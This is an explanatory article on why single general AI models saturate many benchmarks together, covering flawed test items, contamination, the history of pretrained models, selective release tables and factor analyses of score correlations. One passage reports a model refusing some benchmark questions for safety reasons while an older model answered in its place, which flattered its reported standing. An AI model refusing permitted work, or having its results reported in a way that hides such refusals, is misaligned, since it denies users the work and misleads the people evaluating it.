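# Why one general AI model can saturate many unrelated benchmarks at once

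## What does it mean for one model to saturate many benchmarks at once?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. The tasks can be almost anything that someone can grade. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that users reported in public software projects and programmers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code, and its fix counts only if it passes tests that the model never sees. FrontierMath has mathematics problems that typically take a researcher several hours. A model's score is normally the percentage of tasks it does correctly, and researchers call the best score so far the "state of the art".

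A benchmark saturates when the best models all score so close to the highest achievable mark that the test can no longer distinguish them. In recent years, a single new model has often raised the best scores on many unrelated benchmarks on the day of its release. Benchmarks have also been saturating quickly, some within months. Whether these simultaneous gains explain the rapid saturation is harder to determine than it seems.

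### Why the ceiling is usually below 100%

Benchmarks contain mistakes, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) sampled questions from fifteen older benchmarks, gave them to several leading models, and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. One arithmetic problem mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the official answer is 2. Another mentions ten cattle stalls, then twenty in the next sentence. A question about a photograph asks whether a baby is wearing socks, which the photograph does not show, and a calculus question about a curve is missing the curve's equations. They removed 26 of the 300 problems they sampled from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, though their introduction gives a lower error rate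 of 5%.

The practical ceiling is the score that a model with no gaps in its ability would get on the test, faults included. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which introduced a benchmark on British public health guidance, estimated from a hand check of 800 questions that about 5.5% were invalid or ambiguous. Most of the bad questions had two equally good options, so a capable model would still pick the one marked correct about half the time. The expected ceiling is therefore near 97%, rather than the 94.5% you get by subtracting the error rate from 100%.

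Guessing helps less on coding tests, because it rarely produces a working program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one task, the hidden tests require a function name that the description never mentions. The faulty tasks number at least 82, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge might not score above about 84%. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before the audit.

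Every leading model that OpenAI probed, though, could reproduce some of the official fixes or task descriptions, evidently from its training data. This contamination can raise a model's score above what should have been its limit. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

A model's score on a benchmark can exceed the share of tasks that are sound. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the successor test, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, but the best score had already reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. This is probably partly because some of the broken tasks are too lenient. Their tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes.

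Harder, more carefully made benchmarks also contain errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, but *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Selecting for difficulty can even raise the share of errors. A designer who keeps the items that models fail will also keep items with wrong labels, because correct answers to those are marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that human checkers found wrong labels on about 41% of a sample from ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition benchmark.

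In practice, nobody knows a benchmark's ceiling exactly. People infer it from where scores level off, which Vendrow and colleagues say is often around 90–95%, and attribute the remaining errors to bad questions. This is partly wrong. After Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up the fifteen benchmarks in their study, the leading models of early 2025 still made real mistakes on most of them. For example, when asked about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it" is full of ink, several of the models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee.

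### A record, human level and saturation

Announcements of new models tend to treat beating the previous best score, matching a human baseline, and helping to saturate the benchmark as the same thing. The invented scores below, all percentages, show how far apart these can be.

| Invented benchmark | Previous best | New model | Human baseline | Practical ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 81 | 84 | 90 | 96 |
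| Graduate science | 70 | 76 | 65 | 95 |
| Software repair | 42 | 51 | 80 | 85 |
| Contract reading | 66 | 69 | 78 | 93 |
| Chart reading | 58 | 63 | 88 | 94 |
| Desktop computer use | 31 | 40 | 72 | 90 |
| Medical exams | 79 | 83 | 75 | 97 |
| Rare-language translation | 47 | 49 | 85 | 92 |
| Research mathematics | 12 | 19 | 35 | 91 |
| Long-document recall | 74 | 80 | 77 | 98 |

The new model sets a record on all ten benchmarks. It passes the human baseline on graduate science, medical exams and long-document recall, but it saturates none of the ten. It comes closest on school arithmetic, where it is still 12 points below the ceiling, which leaves plenty of room for a better model to score higher.

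A record is the weakest of the three events, because it only requires beating the previous best score. If the invented translation test had 200 items, chance alone would move a score near 50% by three or four points either way, so the gain from 47 to 49 might mean nothing. Real releases also come with tables of this kind. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the one for Google's Gemini 3, which had the model in first place on nineteen varied benchmarks. We can't tell from those nineteen records how many of the tests were near saturation.

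Human baselines depend on who took the test and how hard they tried, and they can be far below a perfect score. David Rein and colleagues, who introduced GPQA, report that people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65% on the full set of 448 questions, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes the experts later recognised (abstract reproduced on the tracking site LLM Stats). These percentages don't apply exactly to GPQA Diamond, which keeps only questions that the expert checkers answered correctly. A model that scores 74% on a test like this has matched highly trained people but still gets about a quarter of the questions wrong. The human baseline is also well below 100% on OSWorld, which tests whether an AI can operate a computer. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts the best score at 66.3%, within six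 points of human performance, which is itself only a little above 70%.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation without using human baselines. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the ceiling, a definition the paper turns into a statistical index. If five leading models all score about 30%, the benchmark cannot separate them either, but the paper calls this stagnation. A new kind of model may later score much higher and make the benchmark useful again.

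GPQA Diamond is a clear case of saturation. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and its *GPQA Diamond* page shows why. On 1 September 2026, the top ten models scored between 93.2% and 95.5%, a spread of about two and a quarter points. The test has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point, and fewer than five questions separated first place from tenth. The sampling error on a single score at that level is about 1.7 points. A model from February still held first place, though companies had released many newer ones since. Older entries on the same list show that the test used to separate models well, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at 31%, o1 at 73% and o3 at 84%.

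Checking which benchmarks companies drop from their announcements is an easier but unreliable way to tell which ones are saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which several models exceed 90%. Saturation is the likely reason in this case, but a developer may also leave out a test because it is expensive to run or the result is unflattering.

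### How one model can sit every test

General pretrained models make it possible for one model to saturate many benchmarks at once. Developers first train such a model on broad data with one objective and then use it for many tasks, rather than building a separate model for each benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of developing these models.

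Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computing power. Developers train the model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and it learns patterns that help it handle new material. Language models typically learn to predict the next piece of text.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model on additional data, often from a single field. For instance, a developer might continue training a general model on a large collection of X-ray images.

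In reinforcement learning, the training process scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring by checking the answer or running the code.

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a growing share of recent improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

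A prompt is the input a person gives a trained model. People can often get the model to do a new task without any further training by describing the task in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples. Vals AI tested models on the GPQA Diamond questions both with five examples and with none.

Prompting lets the same model take tests in chemistry, coding and law, so improving the model can raise its scores on all three. Those gains need not have a single cause, however. Developers can choose post-training data for each subject separately, and the resulting scores may look just like those from a general gain in ability.

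### Together, and sooner

The saturation interval is the time from a benchmark's release to its saturation, so its length depends on how saturation is defined. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses 90%. GPQA came out in November 2023. In Vals AI's scores for the Diamond subset, the first model above 80% was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, and the first above 90% was Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. The interval is about sixteen months with the 80% threshold and two years with the 90% threshold. If saturation instead required the leading models to have similar scores, the date would probably move into 2026. Any claim that intervals are shrinking has to use the same definition throughout, because otherwise the apparent change may only reflect a change of definition.

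Correlated saturation means that several benchmarks saturate close together in time because the same models improve on all of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* follows 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025 and finds that the best scores climbed on every major benchmark, though they passed 90% at different times. A running best score can never fall, so the steady climb is less notable than the fact that it happened on all of the tests. Scores on an easy test and a hard one can rise with the same models even if the tests saturate years apart.

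The claim that benchmarks now saturate together is different from the claim that each benchmark now saturates sooner after its release than benchmarks used to. Stanford HAI makes the second claim, saying that evaluations meant to be challenging for years are "saturated in months". *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* finds that models have passed 80% on nearly all benchmarks from before 2025. This is weak evidence for faster saturation because it doesn't show how long models took to pass 80% on each benchmark, and they have had more time to do so on the older ones.

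Benchmarks could saturate together without saturating any sooner. Suppose ten tests come out in the same year, the best models start at 20% on each, the ceiling is 95%, and each new generation of models improves on all ten at once, at a rate of 15 points a year. All ten saturate after five years. If ten harder tests then come out, and the best models again start at 20% and gain 15 points a year, those tests also saturate together after five years. Scores on the ten tests are perfectly correlated, but the time to saturation hasn't changed. To shorten it, scores would have to rise faster, or new tests would have to start closer to their ceilings. Tests could also saturate sooner but at different times, if ten separate teams, each with a specialised model for one benchmark, all doubled their pace.

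## When did single models begin to overtake many benchmarks together?

For most of the history of AI research, each benchmark usually had its own team and its own system. AlphaGo played Go better than any human, but, as Epoch AI points out, it made no sense to ask it to do anything else. A single model could begin to set records on many benchmarks as the work needed for each task shrank. By 2014, researchers could beat specialised image-recognition systems by training a small classifier on top of a network that others had trained. In October 2018, one pretrained language model set eleven records after a short round of extra training for each task. In March 2023, GPT-4 beat most task-trained systems on a standard set of tests with little more than a prompt.

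### Features borrowed from ImageNet

Until the early 2010s, setting a record in image recognition usually required a pipeline designed for one kind of picture. One system for recognising indoor scenes, such as bakeries and nurseries, took weeks to select and train its detectors for parts of a scene.

In 2012 a neural network won the yearly competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants had to pick the right label for each picture from 1,000 options. To choose a label, such a network first turns the picture into long lists of numbers, called features. *DeCAF* (2013) tested whether the features from a network of this design would also work on other vision tasks.

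In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) tested the idea more widely. They used OverFeat, a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, without changing it. For each picture, they took 4,096 numbers from one of the network's late layers. For each task, they trained only a linear classifier, which weights those numbers and adds them up. This method beat the older, highly tuned systems on all six of their classification datasets. It scored 86.8% against 80.7% on 102 kinds of flower, and 69.0% against 64.0% on indoor scenes.

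The scene result depended on adding cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures. Without them, the score was 58.4%, below the older system's. A more specialised system also still did better at identifying 200 species of bird. Razavian and colleagues scored 61.8%, but another team had reached 65.0% by combining ImageNet features with a method for locating the bird's parts.

### One starting point, many copies

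Language research went through a similar change in 2018. ELMo supplied pretrained features to networks that researchers still designed separately for each task. OpenAI's first GPT kept nearly the same design for every task, and researchers fine-tuned the whole model. Google's BERT followed a few months later. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits the three with revolutionising the field.

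Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained their model on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. For each task, they added one output layer and continued training the whole model on that task's examples. For a task with three possible labels, the new layer adds 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 weights to the about 340 million in the larger version of BERT. This fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's AI processors.

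BERT set records on all eleven tasks reported in its paper. Shortly before, GPT had beaten the best earlier systems on four of eight language-understanding tasks, and the larger version of BERT beat them on all eight. The gains were uneven. BERT raised the best score from 45.4 to 60.5 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, but only from 93.2 to 94.9 for identifying sentiment in film reviews.

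BERT was a single model only in a loose sense. Each task had its own fine-tuned copy, so the eleven records belonged to eleven models built from the same pretrained one. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced Google's T5, which was also a single model only in this sense. T5 takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, so it doesn't need a new output layer for each one. It set records on 18 of 24 tasks, and three of the other six were translation tasks.

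### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE was the first suite of language tasks on which a model's average score passed the human estimate. Alex Wang and colleagues released it in April 2018, with nine English-language tasks and one average score. BERT scored 80.5 that October, against 72.8 for GPT. Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman later estimated human performance at 87.1, using crowdworkers who had only brief training. By June 2019, another pretrained model, XLNet, had scored 88.4. Models beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks at that point, but by enough to lift the overall average above the human one.

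Wang and colleagues released SuperGLUE, a replacement for GLUE, in May 2019. They chose eight tasks that people could do but existing models did badly. The human baseline was 89.8, and their best BERT-based system scored 71.5. T5 reached 88.9 in October 2019. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human baseline in January 2021, with 89.9 for a single model and 90.3 for several combined.

*Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), by the AI company Contextual AI, charts benchmark progress in a widely used format and reports that GLUE saturated within a year and SuperGLUE even faster. The dates don't support this if saturation means reaching the human average, which took about twenty months on SuperGLUE. But T5 had closed 95% of the gap between the first baseline and human performance after only five months, and the last point took fifteen more. Whether SuperGLUE saturated faster than GLUE therefore depends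 on whether that last point counts.

Scores on both suites climbed above 90 after models passed the human average, so passing it hadn't saturated either suite. But it did persuade researchers to move on to harder tests.

### Prompts instead of fine-tuning

The next change, from fine-tuning to prompting, lowered scores at first. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets by prompting alone. It set only a few records, including one for predicting the last word of a passage. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT (69.0) but far below the best fine-tuned system (89.0).

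Google's PaLM (Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tasks when every model had a few examples in the prompt. The comparison did not include fine-tuned systems.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with earlier language models and with the best systems of any kind, including those trained for a particular benchmark. GPT-4 beat the earlier language models on seven academic benchmarks and the best systems on six of them. The exception was DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, where GPT-4 scored 80.9 and a specialised system scored 88.4. The win on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, is less clear-cut because OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data.

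GPT-4 is therefore the first clear case of one unchanged model beating task-trained systems across a varied set of tests. Two of its six records were also close to saturation. It scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible next sentence, and 96.3% on a set of school science questions. Contextual AI called HellaSwag "basically solved" that year.

### Reinforcement learning and the releases of autumn 2026

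In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* dates a new era of models from the same month. In this period developers again trained for particular kinds of task, but within one general model. OpenAI, for example, says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments". Google's Gemini 3, which set nineteen records in November 2025, also belongs to this period.

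The release table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, has 34 rows that measure capability. Astra leads on 28, ties on one and trails on five. Eight of those 28 rows have no score from another company's model, so Astra leads on 20 of the 26 rows that compare it with a competitor.

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" three of these benchmarks. It scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, which requires working attacks on known software flaws. But the next-best model in the ARC-AGI-3 row scored 30.2%, so the test still separates the leading models well, even though it can't measure anything better than Astra. On GPQA Diamond, which was already saturated, all six models in the table score between 92.6% and 96.0%.

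The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its earlier reasoning. Both scores were records, but only the second is near the maximum. On ExploitBench, OpenAI worried that models had already seen the older flaws, so it built a version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%.

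In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counted one or the other in first place on 13 of 15 score lines. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows gains over the previous version on all 15. Among the percentage scores, the smallest gain was about five points, on a knowledge-work test, and the largest was 37, on simulated robotics. No percentage in the table is above 90.

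GPT-6.2 Astra followed eight days later. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists new highs on two science benchmarks and a legal one. Independent results in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) were more mixed. The model leads on scientific research workflows, 3D design and robotics, comes second on physics, factual knowledge and a broad reasoning test, and does no better than GPT-6 Astra on coding.

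| Model | Results reported | First places | Separate training for each task? | How close to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverFeat features, 2014 | 6 image datasets | 6, against older tuned systems | A small classifier | Indoor scenes at 69% |
| BERT, October 2018 | 11 tasks | 11 | Yes | GLUE at 80.5 |
| T5, October 2019 | 24 tasks | 18 | Yes | SuperGLUE at 88.9 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Over two dozen datasets | A few | No | SuperGLUE at 71.8 |
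| PaLM, April 2022 | 29 tasks | 28, against prompted models | No | MMLU at 69% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 7 benchmarks | 6 | No | 2 above 95% |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | At least 19 benchmarks | 19 | No | GPQA Diamond above 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 34 rows | 28, 8 of them without a rival's score | No | 9 rows at 95% or more |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | 15 score lines | 13 | No | None above 90% |
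| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 7 independent results | 3 | No | Robotics at 79 |

Some first places in this table were harder to win than others. BERT had to beat systems built for each task, PaLM had to beat only other prompted models, and recent models mostly compete with other general models.

### Developers choose the rows

Companies choose which benchmarks to include in their release tables. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Fable 5.2 came out about two months apart, but only three benchmarks appear in both in the same version. Anthropic's table leaves out GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, and GPT-6 Astra had already scored 95% or more on each of these. Leaving them out makes sense for showing differences between models, but it also means that a table without scores above 90% is weak evidence of how many benchmarks are saturated.

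Missing scores also limit the comparison in Anthropic's table. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has no score on seven of the fifteen lines, and three lines have no score from any outside competitor. Where scores are present, the test conditions can differ. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Fable 5.2 ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon. On the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, each company's score comes from different tasks. OpenAI's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Anthropic's lists it at 68.1%.

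A benchmark score sometimes comes from more than one model. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5, an earlier release, as state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested. But Fable 5 refused some questions for safety reasons, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers allowed this substitution, but its standing dropped significantly when they counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The effect varied widely by test. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from about 75% to 74%.

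Selective reporting also leaves gaps in the data that researchers use to study benchmarks together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* draws on published reports and outside evaluations but has scores for only 42% of its possible model-benchmark pairs. Developers had stopped running older tests such as HellaSwag on new models, and newer tests didn't exist when the early models came out, so few models from different periods have scores on the same set of tests.

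## How closely do scores on different benchmarks agree, and how much of that is only newer models beating older ones?

A release table shows which model came first on each benchmark, but checking whether benchmarks generally rank models in the same order takes many models with scores on the same tests. In the data researchers have compiled, benchmarks agree strongly. A typical pair has a rank correlation of about 0.7, and one weighted sum of scores often captures three quarters or more of the differences between models. Much of this agreement comes from newer models beating older ones at almost everything, but two studies that removed the effect of release date still found that models scoring higher on one benchmark tended to score higher on others.

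### Comparing two benchmarks

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. The most common kind, the Pearson correlation, measures how close the points lie to a straight line when one benchmark's scores are plotted against another's. Its square is the share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in one benchmark's scores that the line predicts. With a correlation of 0.7, one benchmark predicts about half of the variance in the other.

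A rank correlation compares the order in which two tests rank the models, not the scores themselves. It ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose five models finish first, second, third, fourth and fifth on a mathematics test, and the same five finish second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a coding test. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. For n models whose squared differences add up to D, the rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

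Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for the benchmarks in its public collection. It used ranks because scores level off near a ceiling, so the relation between two benchmarks is usually curved. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI lists the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place on the page and 15 in another, and as 15 in the short newsletter version.

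If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.79 means that a model that outscores another on one benchmark also outscores it on the second benchmark about 80% of the time. For a correlation of 0.68, the figure is about 75%. Knowing which of two models is better at mathematics is therefore almost as useful for predicting which is better at coding as for predicting which will score higher on a different mathematics test.

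The individual correlations are less certain than the median, because some pairs of benchmarks may share as few as five models. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 14 of those have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with any given order. Two unrelated tests would therefore correlate this strongly by chance about 12% of the time.

The models were also released at very different times. METR Time Horizons, which estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests. Epoch AI warns about this effect of release dates but doesn't correct for it.

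### One component for many benchmarks

Fifteen benchmarks have 105 pairwise correlations, too many to take in at once, and principal component analysis condenses them. The researcher first standardises each benchmark's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so each benchmark has a variance of 1 and K benchmarks have a total variance of K. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these standardised scores that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

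If all K benchmarks correlate with each other at the same positive value r, the first component gives each of them the same weight, 1/√K. Its variance has two parts. The benchmarks' own variances contribute K × 1/K = 1. Each benchmark also pairs with K − 1 others, and together those pairs contribute (K − 1)r. Dividing by the total variance gives the first component's share:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

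If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.71, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5, or 77%, of the variance in their standardized scores. If the correlations differ, using their average in the formula gives the minimum share that the first component can explain.

The first principal component can account for most of the variance in scores even when benchmarks agree only moderately. If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first component accounts for 60% of the variance, but each benchmark predicts only a quarter of the variance in any other. Even if the five are uncorrelated, the first component accounts for 20%, because the largest of five components must account for at least a fifth of the total.

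The size of the first component also depends on how the researcher standardises the scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the first component explains 95% of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The tasks all come from one field, so they were likely to agree. But the description also suggests that the analysis standardised each model's scores across tasks, not each task's scores across models. If so, the 95% mostly means that the same tasks are hard for all ten models, which could be true even if the tasks ranked the models differently.

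### Why studies count one factor, three or eight

Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis, but it starts with a model of where scores come from. In the simplest version, each standardised score is a hidden factor shared by all the benchmarks, multiplied by a number called a loading, plus a remainder specific to that benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. Factor analysis is designed to separate the shared part from the remainders, which principal components mix together.

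*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) fitted a factor model to the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The loadings range from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond. LiveCodeBench has a loading of 0.926, so its implied correlation with GPQA Diamond is 0.943 × 0.926 = 0.87, even though LiveCodeBench tests programming and GPQA Diamond tests science.

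Earlier work had found a similar pattern in weaker models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected scores for 591 models on 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. In people, mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40–50%. Part of the gap arises because a language model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which reduces the random error that weakens correlations. For the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation was 0.63.

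The 12 tests were also less varied than 12 separate benchmarks would be, because nine of them consist of questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Three knowledge tests built from MMLU subjects correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac accept that a narrow choice of tests may have inflated the general factor.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is often cited as evidence against a single general factor. Burnell and colleagues studied 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). The factor model fitted poorly, as they expected with so few language models, though a second method grouped the tasks similarly.

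Either three factors or one general component can describe the same data. The average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the formula for K benchmarks, a first principal component would have accounted for at least about 58% of the variance. Researchers usually rotate factors, choosing new axes so that each task loads mainly on one factor. This spreads the shared variance over several factors, which are then correlated with each other. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

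The choice of models and tasks also helped to separate these three factors. The language modelling tasks measure how well a model predicts the next piece of ordinary text, which few current benchmarks measure. Some of the 29 models had only pretraining, while others also had training to follow instructions. The instruction-trained models tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50). A study with only instruction-trained models, or without the text-prediction tasks, might not have found a separate language modelling factor.

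Researchers also need a rule for when to stop adding factors. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with a variance above 1, because such a component accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. Parallel analysis is stricter. It keeps a component only if its variance exceeds that of 95% of components from random data of the same size, often made by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one set of six benchmarks and nine models has a second component with a variance of 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep it, but parallel analysis drops it because shuffled data can reach 1.92.

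Parallel analysis doesn't always retain just one factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, yet parallel analysis retained up to three. Maimon and colleagues counted eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. They used Kaiser's rule together with a threshold for the total variance explained, according to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026).

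Zhu's own study, of 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting for how much it reasons) on 12 benchmarks, shows that the right number of factors can depend on what they are used for. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance in scores, and parallel analysis kept only that one. But when Zhu hid a benchmark of paid work or tool use and predicted its scores from the rest, an average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variance, and three factors predicted 81%. The extra factors contained some information even though they were too weak to count as separate abilities under parallel analysis. They improved prediction only with linear methods, which fitted best.

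In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores, and tried to predict them using different numbers of factors. They settled on two factors because two gave the smallest error. The first orders models by general strength, and the second separates long-document and coding tests from competition mathematics and web search.

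Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using individual answers from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They preferred a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this structure scored 0.95 at predicting held-out answers, while a single factor scored 0.90. The most flexible structure matched the correlations best but scored only 0.77 on held-out answers, a sign that it had fitted noise.

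| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Structure | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three correlated factors | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests, nine from MMLU | A general factor and one narrower factor | 66% for the general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor | 75% |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | A general factor and one per benchmark | No comparable figure |
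| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | One component | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | One component | 79% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133, with most scores missing | Two components | Over 90% for both together |

The percentages in the last column aren't strictly comparable. Ilić and Gignac report 66%, for example, but given their average correlation of 0.73, a first principal component would account for at least 75% of the variance. In all the studies, nearly all the correlations are positive, and one dimension accounts for much more of the variance than any other unless the researcher uses a rotation that spreads that variance across several dimensions.

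### Removing the effect of release date

Release dates alone could create much of this agreement. If scores on two tests both rose between 2023 and 2025, they will correlate across models from those years, even if separate work caused each rise.

David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* measured how closely benchmark scores track release date. He used the 19 models with scores on all five of his benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line of score against release date. The line explained 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, the lowest of the five, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, the highest.

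The square roots of these shares, about 0.69 and 0.85, are the benchmarks' correlations with release date. If GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had only release date in common, their correlation with each other would be the product of the two, √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58. Release date alone could therefore produce a correlation not far below the median in Epoch AI's collection, even if the benchmarks measured no shared ability.

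Krakauer then detrended the scores by subtracting the line from each one. What remains is how much better or worse a model did than expected for its date. All ten correlations between these remainders were positive, averaging 0.71, whereas the remainders would be unrelated if dates alone caused the agreement. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but it still passed parallel analysis. On a set of four benchmarks that leaves out GPQA Diamond and has complete scores for 22 models, the share fell from 93% to 81%.

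The paper compares an average correlation of 0.71 after detrending with a raw average of 0.82, but the 0.82 comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. A first principal component that explains 90% of the variance on five benchmarks implies a raw average correlation of about 0.87, so removing the date trend lowered the correlations somewhat more than the paper's comparison suggests.

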